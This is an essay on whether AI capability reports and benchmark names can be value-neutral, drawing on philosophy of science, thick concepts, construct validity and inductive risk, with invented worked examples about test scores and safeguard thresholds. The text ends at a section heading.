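# Can descriptions of AI capabilities be value-neutral?

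## What a capability report says, and five senses of "value-neutral"

A capability report is a public account of what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Developers publish them in system cards, which present a new model's test results and safety assessment. Government institutes and academics publish their own, and journalists summarize them. Companies use the results to choose products, and regulators use them to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards.

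Statements in capability reports usually look like plain description: a model "reasons", performs "at expert level", or has or has not crossed a danger threshold. A statement is value-neutral when it is free of judgements about what is good, important or worth avoiding, and many sentences in these reports are hard to classify by that standard. For example, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several AI companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests "could not rule out" that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is partly a finding about tests, but someone also had to decide how much help is meaningful, and how much doubt is too much when the possible harm is a biological weapon.

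### From a test to a headline

In an invented example, a developer gives its new model a 100-problem test named "Expert Scientific Reasoning". The model solves 78 problems on the first attempt. With ten attempts per problem, it solves 91 at least once. Graduates given an hour average 65, and a panel of specialists averages 85. The developer's policy is to add safeguards to any model that scores 80 or higher.

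Evaluators make several choices to produce those numbers, beginning with the task. They usually care about a construct, an abstract ability such as being good at mathematics, that can't be observed directly. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, in its entry on AI model evaluation, uses the multiplication of three-digit numbers as a stand-in for mathematical ability. The evaluator writes 1,000 such problems and then chooses a scoring rule, such as accuracy, the share of answers that are exactly correct, or mean error, the average distance from the correct answer. A model that always missed by one would score zero on accuracy but very well on mean error.

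Results also depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, extra attempts and tuning that testers use to get a model's best performance. In the invented case, allowing ten attempts instead of one adds 13 points, as much as the model's lead over the graduates. Published studies often omit these details. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering, only 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts disclosed whether the mode was on. They argue that without such details, a claim about capability is really a claim about a testing configuration.

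A score of 78 means little by itself, so reports compare it with something else, often a human baseline, which is the measured performance of particular people on the same tasks. With this score, whether the model is ahead or behind depends on whether those people are graduates or specialists.

The test also needs a name, and the name covers far more than the 100 problems. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, uses a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman: any set of observations fits several generalisations that make different predictions about the next case. Success on a legal benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) fits both "general legal reasoning" and "answering supplied-text legal questions". Both descriptions match every scored item, and they differ only on other kinds of task, such as writing a memo that requires searching current law. More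 questions of the same kind would not help to choose between them. "Expert Scientific Reasoning" also has a narrower alternative, something like "answering science problems that have one checkable answer".

A developer may then apply a capability threshold to the scores. This is a defined level of capability at which a developer or a law calls for extra safeguards, and in the invented case it is 80. The last stage is the headline, where qualifications tend to disappear. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" as a category instead of the model tested. They describe a made-up but typical study of a small, cheap model with no reasoning mode, tools or web search. Its abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper then runs the headline "AI fails at clinical diagnosis".

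Nobody in that story needs to lie. The invented numbers allow all of these true sentences:

- The model solved 78 of 100 problems at the first attempt.
- The model failed on 22 of 100 problems at the first attempt.
- It made 37% fewer errors than the graduates (22 against 35).
- It made 47% more errors than the specialists (22 against 15).
- With ten attempts per problem, it beat the specialists' average.
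- Even with ten attempts per problem, it never solved nine of them.
- Its first-attempt score was below the level at which the developer adds safeguards.
- Its ten-attempt score was 11 points above that level.

An admirer and a critic could each write a whole press release from this list.

Getting from a score to a practical decision takes even more steps, and the reasoning can fail even when each step is sound. One study may measure a model alone while another measures lawyers who use a product built on it. Both may be right, but, as Reynolds argues, the conclusion of one need not supply the starting point of the other. Vendors advertised legal-research tools as free of hallucinations (invented facts or citations) because of how the tools were built. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

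### Performance, capability, propensity and risk

The figure of 78 is a measure of performance, meaning what a system did in a given test under given conditions. Capability is what the system would reliably succeed at if someone set it to the task. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes a similar definition from the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Bengio and colleagues tie capability more closely to test conditions, defining it as what a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". Under either definition, a score alone does not establish a capability. Jo and Wilson (2025) point out in *Position* that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability already has a theory, perhaps unstated, of what it means to be capable at the task. For example,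 someone who takes it to mean success on the first attempt will cite the 78, while someone who takes it to mean success within ten attempts will cite the 91.

A propensity is what a model tends to do, and it can spoil the results of a perfectly capable system. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, describe a system that is able to assign staff to tasks optimally but assigns them badly because of a bias about gender or age. They also put the contrast into mathematics. In a standard model of capability, the probability of success on a task is

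P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the system's capability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply success changes around that difficulty. When θ equals b the probability is one half. It keeps rising as θ grows, so extra capability never hurts. For a propensity, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply a rising curve by a falling one, which makes success likely only inside a band. Their illustration is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average the gambles are worth $15 and $5, so the best choice is the even chance of $30. A reckless system goes for the $500 and an over-cautious one takes the $10. "Too cautious" has a clear meaning here because average winnings supply a standard. It is less obvious what would supply one for bluntness, say, or deference.

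Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, so estimating risk requires a view of what counts as harm and how bad it is. It also requires facts that no capability test contains, such as who will have access to the model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the European Union's code of practice for AI providers requires them to examine propensities and affordances (roughly, what a model's setting lets it do) as sources of risk, in addition to capabilities. The invented developer's rule about 80 is a rule for managing risk, although it uses only a performance score.

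### The value-free ideal

Philosophers of science argued about neutrality long before there were AI models to test, and much of their recent argument concerns the value-free ideal. This is the view that social, moral and political values should play no part in the core of scientific reasoning, where scientists accept or reject claims. The standard formulation comes from Heather Douglas, a critic of the ideal, who wrote in 2009 that judgements in that core should be "as free as humanly possible of all social and ethical values". In his 2025 chapter *Characterizing the Value-Free Ideal*, the philosopher Kevin Elliott starts from this formulation and finds that it is one version among many.

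Every version of the ideal allows some values, such as accuracy and consistency, which philosophers class as epistemic because they help to identify true theories. The ideal is meant to exclude non-epistemic values, such as moral, social, political or commercial ones, and only from some of what scientists do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* lists four stages at which values may enter: choosing a problem, gathering evidence, accepting a hypothesis, and spreading and applying the results. Almost everyone allows them at the first and last stages. Elliott's longer list includes formulating concepts and framing results for an audience, where the ideal's supporters have more room to disagree.

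| Where values may enter | In the invented case | What defenders of the ideal hold |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of question | Testing science problems and not, say, patience with a confused student | They allow values |
| Concepts | Naming the test "Expert Scientific Reasoning" | Some allow values |
| Gathering evidence | Picking the 100 problems and the number of attempts | They disagree; stricter versions exclude values |
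| Accepting a claim | Concluding that the model is below the safeguard level | They exclude values |
| Communication | Leading with the 78 solved or the 22 failed | They disagree |
| Use | Adding safeguards at 80 | They allow values |

The entry for concepts comes from Menon and Stegenga, two defenders of the value-free ideal who, in Elliott's account, want values out of scientific inference only. They also hold that scientists do better work by pursuing the ideal, even though nobody can reach a completely value-free science. In *Bias in science can and must be exposed*, written for general readers, Stegenga urges scientists to do all they can to keep their politics and ethics out of their research. De Melo-Martín and Intemann, whom Elliott also discusses, read the ideal as a ban on scientists' own values, so a scientist who relied on the public's values would comply with it. Elliott reports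 that most philosophers of science now reject Douglas's version of the ideal. Elliott thinks other versions might survive, but that researchers would learn more from discussing how to manage values than from attacking or defending value freedom.

Whether scientists can be value-free is a separate question from whether they should try to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the name "Value-Neutrality Thesis" for the claim that scientists can, at least in principle, gather evidence and accept theories without making non-epistemic value judgements. Whether descriptions of AI capabilities can be value-neutral is also a question about what is possible, but it concerns published sentences as well as the reasoning behind them. A sentence can be neutral in at least five ways.

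### Five senses of neutrality

A statement is neutral *in selection* if choosing what to measure and report required no judgement about what matters. Defenders of the value-free ideal do not ask for this demanding kind of neutrality when they let values guide the choice of question. In AI testing, the choice of what to measure has large consequences. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) argues that benchmark design determines what researchers can recognise as progress. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) warns that firms have growing incentives to shape benchmark design as more comes to depend on the scores.

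A statement is neutral *in wording* if none of its words praise or blame. "The model solved 78 problems" is neutral in this sense, but "an impressive 78" and "a mere 78" are not. Words such as "expert" and "dangerous" are harder to classify because they seem to describe and evaluate at once. Philosophers call the ideas they express thick concepts.

A claim is neutral *in grounds* if accepting it requires no judgement about which errors are worse. Anyone can check from the test records that the model solved 78 of the 100 problems. But the claim that its true success rate is below 80% goes beyond those records. If the problems are a random sample from a larger stock, the usual 95% interval for that rate runs from about 69% to 85%. Anyone who accepts the claim therefore risks being wrong. Philosophers call this inductive risk, and how much of it is tolerable may depend on how bad the consequences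 of a mistake would be.

Neutrality *between parties* means that people with opposed values can all accept the statement. An investor in the company and a campaigner for a halt to AI development can agree that the model scored 78 and that the developer's rule sets the threshold at 80, even if one thinks 80 is absurdly low and the other thinks it is recklessly high.

Finally, a statement is neutral *in effect* if it influences readers only through the information it contains. A report can frighten people and still be neutral in this sense, provided the facts cause the fear. "Solved 78 of 100" and "failed on 22 of 100" contain the same information, so if readers of the second think worse of the model, at least one of the two is not neutral in effect. We can only find out whether this happens by testing both phrasings on readers.

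None of these five senses is the same as accuracy. The false statement "The model solved 87 of 100 problems" is worded as neutrally as one with the correct figure.

A description can be value-neutral in one sense but not in another. "With ten attempts per problem, the model solved 91 of 100" contains no praise, and an investor and a campaigner can both check it against the records. But it fails in selection if the developer left out the first-attempt score of 78 because 91 would sell better. "A model that helps novices make nerve gas is dangerous" fails in wording, since "dangerous" marks something as worth avoiding, but it passes between parties, since people who agree on little else will accept it. "The model's capability is below the safeguard level" passes in wording, since its terms are all technical, but fails between parties. The first-attempt score is only two points below the level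 and the ten-attempt score is well above it, so anyone who accepts the sentence must first weigh the harm of a needless safeguard against the harm of a missing one.

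## Words that describe and evaluate at once, and the names of tests

An editor who wants a capability report to be neutral in wording can delete "impressive" and "a mere", but deleting words such as "robust", "harmful" and "intelligent" also removes information. Someone who calls a model robust is praising it and also saying, roughly, that it keeps working when conditions change.

Such words express thick concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* contrasts these with thin concepts such as good, bad, right and wrong, which evaluate while describing very little. Someone who calls an act selfish is normally criticising it, and is also saying that the person put their own interests ahead of other people's. Words such as "square" and "wombat" only describe. The label "thick" comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who wrote in 1985 that these concepts are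 both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world". For example, whether an act was cruel depends on what happened, and its cruelty usually gives people a reason to avoid acting that way.

If the descriptive and evaluative parts of a word's meaning can be separated, someone writing a capability report can keep the description and drop the evaluation. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1950s about whether the two can be separated.

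### Taking the evaluation out

According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, R. M. Hare thought that a thick word has both a descriptive and an evaluative meaning, and that the descriptive meaning is "more firmly attached". We would still understand free-market enthusiasts if they began to use "selfish" as praise, but not if they began to call generous acts selfish.

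Philippa Foot objected that a description can bring an evaluation with it. If a remark causes offence by showing a lack of respect, it is rude, and to call it rude is to condemn it. So anyone who accepts the description seems to be stuck with the condemnation. The same reasoning would run like this for an AI model:

- The model's accuracy falls by less than one point when users reword the questions.
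- So the model is robust.
- So the model is good in a way.

The usual reply is to apply the argument to a word whose values many people reject, such as "lewd". By Foot's reasoning, an overt sexual display is lewd, and therefore bad. But many people accept that something is an overt sexual display without condemning it, and they don't contradict themselves. Similarly, a reader could accept the figure for reworded questions and see nothing good in it, perhaps because the model is a tool for fraud. Foot answered people who accept the description but won't use the word by saying that a dried plum is still a prune even if you refuse to call it one. That defends the step from the figure to "robust", but not the step from "robust" to "good".

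John McDowell gave another argument that a thick word can't be split into a neutral description and an attitude. If it could, an outsider could learn from the description alone exactly which things the word applies to, without grasping why its users care. McDowell thought this impossible. Someone who can't imagine the sexual morality behind "lewd" might memorise every past example and still misjudge the next one. Williams and Hilary Putnam also held that description and evaluation are fused in thick concepts.

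Someone with no idea of what hurts people could study thousands of chatbot replies that reviewers had marked "harmful" and might conclude that the word covers slurs and bomb recipes. If the next reply were a strict diet plan for a user who had just described the symptoms of an eating disorder, they might not recognize it as harmful, because it resembles nothing on their list.

McDowell's argument has a gap, though. He assumes that if the two parts are separate, the descriptive part must pick out the right cases by itself. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka deny this. In their analysis, calling a distribution of goods "just" means that it is good and that it has certain unspecified features that make distributions good. This separates evaluation from description, yet an outsider still can't apply the word without knowing which features those are. They also find that some thick words contain a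 further evaluation inside the description. A courageous act is good because the agent accepts a risk for the sake of goods that outweigh it, and nobody can identify such acts without a view on what counts as a good.

This seems to me the most useful idea in the dispute when applied to AI. "Robust" means something like "good, because performance holds up under the changes that matter". A careful writer can drop "good" but still has to decide which changes matter, and a bank worried about misspelt questions will decide differently from an army worried about deliberate attacks.

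Pekka Väyrynen holds that the overall praise or blame a thick word conveys is not part of its meaning. His evidence is that people who reject the ideal of chastity avoid saying "Isolde is chaste", but also avoid "Isolde isn't chaste" and "Is Isolde chaste?", neither of which asserts that she is. If approval were part of what the first sentence asserts, denying the sentence should remove it. In the right setting, people also use thick words without the usual evaluation, as when someone who enjoyed a carnival regrets that it wasn't lewd and hopes for better next year. Väyrynen concludes that the evaluation is a background assumption, which listeners pick up because they know how people normally use the word.

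On Väyrynen's account, the literal meaning of "the model is robust" is neutral, but readers will usually take it as praise, and a disclaimer may not stop them. "Isolde is chaste, but by that I'm not saying that she's good in any way" sounds wrong to most people, and experiments by Pascale Willemsen and Kevin Reuter support that impression. A writer could honestly state that they use "robust" in a purely technical sense and still leave readers with a favorable impression of the model.

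### Nagel's distinction and mixed claims

Scientists need a working rule while philosophers debate this, and Ernest Nagel offered one in 1961 by distinguishing characterising judgements from appraising ones. We characterise something when we judge how far it has the features that define some condition or ideal, and we appraise it when we endorse the ideal and judge whether the thing lives up to it. In Nagel's example, a doctor can find that a patient's blood has the defining features of anaemia without taking a view on whether anaemia is bad.

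The natural way to follow Nagel is to turn an appraisal into a conditional. Holroyd (2023), in *Evaluating Alexandrova on Nagel*, imagines an economist who finds that class correlates with lifetime saving. "Class" could refer to occupation, family background or self-identification, so the economist should write that *if* class means self-identification, it correlates with lifetime saving. Similarly, an AI developer could write that if "harmful output" means instructions for building a weapon, the new model produces less harmful output than the old one. People who disagree about what else is harmful can still accept that claim.

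The philosopher Anna Alexandrova argues in *Can the science of well-being be objective?* that some scientific hypotheses contain value judgements. She calls these mixed claims. A mixed claim is an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation in which at least one variable is defined in a way that presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic judgement. "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being" is one. Psychologists variously measure well-being as a favourable balance of emotions, as satisfaction with life and as flourishing, and choosing between these means taking a position on what makes a life go well. "Safety training makes models less harmful" has the same structure.

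Mixed claims would involve values even if the evidence were complete, whereas inductive risk arises because evidence is incomplete. A developer who could inspect every reply a model will ever give would not risk generalising wrongly from a sample, but would still have to decide which replies counted as harmful.

Alexandrova objects to Nagel that the conditional only moves the value judgement to an earlier point, since someone must choose the definition that follows the "if". She rejects three obvious ways to avoid choosing. Researchers could adopt the community's own definition, but communities disagree internally. They could report results under every definition, but there are too many, since traditions outside psychology have understood well-being as knowledge of God or as a meditative state. They could leave definitions to philosophers and the public, but Alexandrova replies that value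 judgements arise throughout a study, and that scientists learn things that help them make these judgements well. For example, developmental psychologists who know what institutions do to orphans have good grounds for thinking that attachment matters to a child's well-being.

Holroyd accepts that the choice of definition involves values but thinks researchers should write the conditional anyway. Writing it stops a later economist from applying a result about self-described class to occupational class, and it prompts someone to test the other definitions. I find Holroyd's position more convincing for capability reports, since a conditional can be neutral between parties even when its author had political reasons for choosing the definition.

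It only works while people remember the "if". Alexandrova warns of inattention, where researchers stop noticing the value judgements they make, and of imposition, where they apply values that the people under study have good reason to reject. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes what looks like inattention in AI. The benchmark RealToxicityPrompts relies on Perspective, an automated tool that scores text for hateful and toxic language. Strictly, the benchmark's results hold if toxicity is whatever Perspective scores highly. The paper reports that developers and researchers have come to treat it as the accepted standard for toxicity, despite the tool's biases.

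### From intelligence to benchmarks

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023), in *Making Intelligence*, go further and argue that nobody can build a value-neutral AI benchmark, or should want to. They draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's work on IQ research. The central line of their argument runs as follows:

1. Intelligence, in the sense in which people can have more or less of it, is a thick concept.
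2. Which abilities count as intelligence therefore depends partly on what people value.
3. AI benchmarks resemble intelligence tests: their designers set standard tasks, score performance and rank the results.
4. So the choice of tasks for an AI benchmark also depends on what people value.

"Intelligent" is usually a compliment, but people who fear AI can say without contradiction that the next model will be more intelligent and that this is terrible news, just as the reveller could want a lewder carnival. If Väyrynen is right, the praise is not part of the word's meaning, and the concept is thick only in a loose sense. The argument can still work without the praise, because it depends only on the kind of evaluation that Elstein and Hurka found inside "courageous". To say which abilities count, you need a view on which abilities are worth having.

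Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li point out that definitions of intelligence vary between and within cultures and that experts disagree about which abilities to include. They attribute this to differences in values and interests. But people can disagree about a definition for other reasons. For example, astronomers argued for years over whether Pluto was a planet, though few of them had moral views about it.

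The history of testing is better evidence that values help determine what counts as intelligence. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon devised the first IQ test in 1905 to help institutions identify pupils with learning difficulties, and British schools later used intelligence tests to sort children into more and less academic streams. What schools wanted from children influenced what the testers looked for. Researchers also defend IQ tests by showing that scores predict health, education and success at work, outcomes they pick because people care about them. So the claim seems right, though more because of what people wanted the tests for than because of any fact about the word "intelligence".

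The comparison with AI benchmarks only partly works. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li say that benchmarks both describe and evaluate systems, because a higher score means more success. But success under a scoring rule does not imply approval. A developer may be dismayed if its new model outscores the previous one on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, so the ranking only characterises the models, in Nagel's terms.

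Their argument is stronger for the choice of tasks, because a language model could be set endless tasks and someone has to pick. SuperGLUE, a benchmark that averages scores on eight language tasks to measure progress toward "general-purpose language understanding", does not present its choice of tasks as a matter of values. HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which includes a task on detecting toxic text, says openly that its tasks were chosen for their social importance.

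This shows that the selection of benchmarks is not value-neutral, but many defenders of the value-free ideal never required it to be. Anderson's own argument allows for value-neutral facts and places the values in deciding which facts are worth finding.

The more serious problem arises when someone gives the chosen tasks a general name. That model A beat model B on eight tasks is a plain fact, but calling model A "better at understanding language" also involves a judgement that these eight are the tasks that matter. A reader who sees only the general claim can't tell that anyone made that judgement, because the choice of tasks has become part of what "understanding language" means.

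### Replacing the word with a number

If the word causes the trouble, researchers could report a technical quantity instead. For human intelligence, the psychologists Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham propose studying Spearman's *g*, a statistical factor whose boundaries they regard as a matter of "statistical observation".

The starting point is that people who do well on one mental task, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as visual puzzles or repeating a string of digits. The simplest model of this is

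x_ij = λ_j g_i + e_ij

where x_ij is how far person i's score on task j lies above or below the average, g_i is that person's level on a hidden factor common to all the tasks, λ_j is how strongly task j depends on the factor, and e_ij is everything else. A statistician estimates g from the correlations between tasks, and doesn't have to decide which tasks show "real" intelligence. Researchers attribute up to nearly half of the variation in IQ scores to it. They can fit the same kind of number to the scores of AI models on many benchmarks.

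This objection is correct about wording. The sentence "The model's fitted score is 1.3" contains no praise, and people with opposed values can check the calculation.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that *g* covers only what all the tasks have in common. Researchers also study narrower abilities, such as working memory, and they still disagree about how many of these there are and what to call them. Most AI benchmarks concern narrower abilities too. And before anyone can estimate a common factor, someone has to choose the tasks. An invented comparison of two models shows how much can depend on that choice, even with simple averages:

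| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on each coding task | 90 | 70 |
| Score on each conversation task | 60 | 80 |
| Average over three coding tasks and one conversation task | 82.5 | 72.5 |
| Average over one coding task and three conversation tasks | 67.5 | 77.5 |

Model A scores higher on one set of tasks and model B on the other. Statistical fitting still leaves the result dependent on the choice of tasks. It gives a task more weight when its scores correlate with those on the other tasks, so a set with three similar coding tasks tends to produce a factor weighted towards coding.

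This reply is weaker if the factor comes out almost the same for every broad set of tasks, because the choice of tasks would then hardly affect the result. The psychologist Ian Deary notes long-standing worries that *g* might differ from one set to another, but only measurement can settle whether it does. The more closely AI models' scores on different tasks correlate, the less the choice of tasks will matter.

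People will also ask why they should care about a fitted score of 1.3. The researcher has to say that it predicts something important or that it measures intelligence, and both answers bring back the judgements the number was supposed to avoid. *Is Well-being a Number?* similarly complains that designers of well-being questionnaires mostly check them against similar questionnaires or easily observed behaviour, which turns a philosophical problem into a technical one and hides the value judgements in it.

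### What the name of a test adds

Most benchmarks are named with ordinary words that suggest an ability. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. To conclude that a model has ability X because it solved a set of items, evaluators have to define X and argue that a high score on those items is evidence of it.

Several kinds of evidence can support that argument. The tasks should cover all the important parts of the ability (content validity). Scores should agree with those from other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) but not too closely with those from tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). They should also predict later performance and remain valid outside the laboratory. If "reasoning" scores rose and fell exactly with scores on a test of general knowledge, the name would be in doubt. *What AI Benchmarks Actually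 Measure* (2026) adapts the convergent and discriminant checks to 56 AI benchmarks.

The definition of a capability depends on who is asking. Branford and Kraft give the example of mathematical ability. A software engineer may want to know how accurate a model will be in a particular application, while a cognitive scientist may want to compare it with human thinking. Each should choose a definition that suits their purpose and then check whether the test matches it.

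In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. They started with 46,114 articles published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model reduced them to 522. Then 29 experts chose the final 445 and coded each one against a list of questions about its definitions, tasks, scoring and claims.

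The reviewers found that 78.2% of the articles defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the phenomenon had many possible definitions or no clear one. About 59% of all the articles therefore either used a contested definition or gave none. Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, even though the reviewers were fairly generous about what counted and accepted authors' suggestions that their design captured users' intentions better. When comparing results, 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

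These percentages are approximate. Two people reviewed a sample of 46 articles, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released outside conferences, so it may not describe the ones in product announcements. People can also dispute a definition without disagreeing about values. Experts who disagree about "reasoning", the most common subject in the review, may just have different theories of how it works. Disagreement about "harmlessness", an example that Bean and colleagues give, is probably partly about what is bad.

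A benchmark may still be valid even if its authors never checked its validity, so Branford and Kraft conclude too quickly from figures like these that many benchmarks are "largely useless".

The name of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, does little harm. Its creators say that the problems need only basic arithmetic and are useful for probing "informal reasoning", and Bean and colleagues judge it generally valid as a test of grade-school maths. They are uneasy when people treat "math problems" as a test of "logical reasoning". Even "grade-school maths" may have overstated what some models could do, because their scores dropped significantly on new questions of the same kind. The likely cause does not involve anyone's values. Test questions were in the training data, a problem known as contamination, so models could partly recall the answers.

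The name "Humanity's Last Exam" suggests more than the test measures. The test is a collection of very hard academic questions, and the paper says that high accuracy would demonstrate "expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions" and cutting-edge scientific knowledge. That claim is fairly careful, since it is limited to questions with answers that a marker can check. But the word "exam" invites a comparison with human students. We trust exams for people partly because a student who can answer questions on pharmacology has usually spent years doing related things that the exam leaves out, and a model may not have done any of them. "Last" suggests that nothing will be left to examine once a model passes, and "Humanity's" makes the result sound like a contest between species. A name like "Hard Academic Questions with Checkable Answers" would match the items better.

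In the original version of ARC-AGI, the solver sees a few pairs of small coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The last three letters of the name stand for artificial general intelligence. A high score fits both "learns general skills from few examples" and "finds rules in coloured grids". Reynolds raised the same problem about legal benchmarks. The name also reflects a view that picking up new rules quickly is central to intelligence. Someone who put more weight on knowledge or on dealing with other people would have written a different test. A designer could answer that the name states a research goal and doesn't describe what a high score proves. That's reasonable, but a score next to the letters "AGI" still looks like a measurement of AGI.

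Branford and Kraft suspect that commercial motives help keep such talk going, since the companies that profit from claims of human-like ability are also the ones people treat as best informed. They offer this as a plausible assumption and don't test it. Commercial motives would explain why names tend to overstate ability, although academics who want citations have a similar incentive.

### Four descriptions in order

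Some common descriptions can therefore be ranked from most to least evaluative. One test is what a person has to judge to apply the description. Another is whether people can use it without approving or disapproving.

| Description | What someone must judge to apply it | Can people use it without praise or blame? |
|---|---|---|
| "Harmful" | What is bad for people | Hardly: "harmful, but not bad for anyone" is close to a contradiction |
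| "Intelligent" | Which abilities are worth counting | Yes, with some effort: "more intelligent, unfortunately" |
| "Robust" | Which changes in conditions matter | Easily: "robust malware" |
| "Solves quadratic equations" | Which equations, and how often | Yes, in almost any setting |

A developer can replace "harmful" with a neutrally worded list of forbidden outputs. But when a new kind of output appears, nobody can tell whether it belongs on the list without asking whether it is bad for someone. McDowell's argument is most persuasive in such cases.

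The order of the two middle entries is open to debate. I put "robust" lower because researchers can fix its meaning fairly easily. Once they list the changes they tried, such as misspellings, rewordings and a different order of answers, there is little left to dispute except whether they should have tried others. Psychologists have tried to define "intelligent" for more than a century and still disagree.

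"Solves quadratic equations" is as close to pure description as capability reports usually get, but it still requires judgment. Bean and colleagues point out that exams taken without a calculator use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so success on those problems may not carry over to larger numbers. A model might solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0 every time and often fail on x² − 5,183x + 6,637,192 = 0, though both have whole-number solutions. Anyone who writes that the model "solves quadratic equations" has to decide how many equations to test and how many failures to allow.

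## How much evidence is enough to say that a model can or cannot do something

A tester can try only some quadratic equations, but the report will make a claim about all of them. This gap between what was tested and what is claimed matters more when the task is dangerous. Suppose a model fails in all of 50 attempts to write working malware. If its true success rate is 1%, it had a 61% chance of failing all 50 (0.99 to the 50th power). It would take about 300 failed attempts to bring that chance below 5%. Someone has to decide whether 50 failures are enough to write "the model cannot write malware", or whether to pay for 250 more attempts.

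This question is about neutrality in grounds, meaning whether people can accept a claim without judging which errors are worse. The argument from inductive risk is the best-known argument that they can't.

### The argument from inductive risk

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the argument its classic form. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Accepting and rejecting claims is part of a scientist's job.
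2. Evidence never makes a claim certain, so to accept one is to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong is "strong enough" depends on how bad it would be to accept the claim if it is false, or to reject it if it is true.
4. How bad an error would be is, at least partly, a moral question.
5. So scientists make value judgements as part of their job.

We would want very strong evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, because a mistake could kill people. We would accept weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles had no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever asked themselves the question in that form.

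Researchers who use statistical tests still have to choose how much evidence is enough. Using the common 5% significance level means accepting about a one in twenty chance of finding an effect when there is none. Rudner quotes a textbook that lists 5%, 1% and 0.3% as the usual levels and says there is "nothing sacred" about them.

Rudner wrote about the final decision to accept or reject a hypothesis. Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) extended his argument to earlier stages of research, using studies of whether dioxins (a group of toxic chemicals) cause cancer. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats given dioxin for two years. Pathologists re-examined the liver slides in 1980 and 1990 and counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven experts in the 1990 review couldn't agree on how to classify the slides, so they took a majority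 vote. Counting every borderline slide as healthy makes dioxin look safer, which may expose the public to harm, while counting them all as cancerous may burden industry with needless regulation.

People who grade AI models' answers have to decide how to count borderline ones. Say a model writes 100 sets of instructions for growing a dangerous bacterium, and experts find that 6 would work, 85 would fail and 9 are borderline. The success rate is 6% or 15%, depending on whether the graders count the borderline sets as successes.

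Douglas also gives the argument a moral form. Rudner held that scientists can't avoid weighing errors, while Douglas holds that they *ought* to weigh them, because scientists have the same duty as anyone else to think about the foreseeable results of their mistakes. Values have only an indirect role here. They affect how much evidence to demand but never count as evidence themselves, so a developer's wish for a model to be harmless is no reason to believe that it is. The argument doesn't apply where there is almost no uncertainty, or where a mistake would have no effects outside the research.

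### A rule for writing "the model lacks this capability"

Some arithmetic shows how much the weighing can matter. Imagine a reporter who must either write "the model lacks this capability" or decline to write it. Let *p* be the probability, given the evidence, that the model has the capability. If the reporter writes the sentence and the model does have the capability, the report gives a false reassurance, which costs M. If the reporter declines and the model lacks the capability, the report raises a false alarm, which costs F. Correct reports cost nothing. The expected costs are then:

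- for writing the sentence, *p* × M
- for declining to write it, (1 − *p*) × F

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, uses a standard principle called the Bayes criterion, by which the rational choice is the one with the best expected result. By that principle, the reporter should write the sentence only when *p*M < (1 − *p*)F. Moving the terms that contain *p* to one side gives *p*(F + M) < F, and so

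*p* < F / (F + M)

If the two errors are equally bad, the limit is 1/2, or 50%. If a false reassurance is 99 times worse than a false alarm, it is 1/100, or 1%. Now take two careful reporters who have read the same test results and both put *p* at 5%:

| | Reporter who thinks the errors equally bad (M = 1, F = 1) | Reporter who thinks a false reassurance 99 times worse (M = 99, F = 1) |
|---|---|---|
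| Highest *p* at which to write "lacks" | 50% | 1% |
| Expected cost of writing it | 0.05 | 4.95 |
| Expected cost of declining | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| What the reporter writes | "The model lacks this capability" | "The model may have this capability" |

The reporters disagree about how bad a false reassurance would be, but a reader who saw only the two sentences would think they disagreed about the model. The wording changes at the point where a reporter considers a false reassurance 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

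The rule needs only the ratio of the two harms, which helps because nobody can reliably quantify the harm of an epidemic. But even the ratio between the harm of an epidemic and that of a delayed product launch would be hard to defend to someone who disagreed.

### Jeffrey, Levi and Betz

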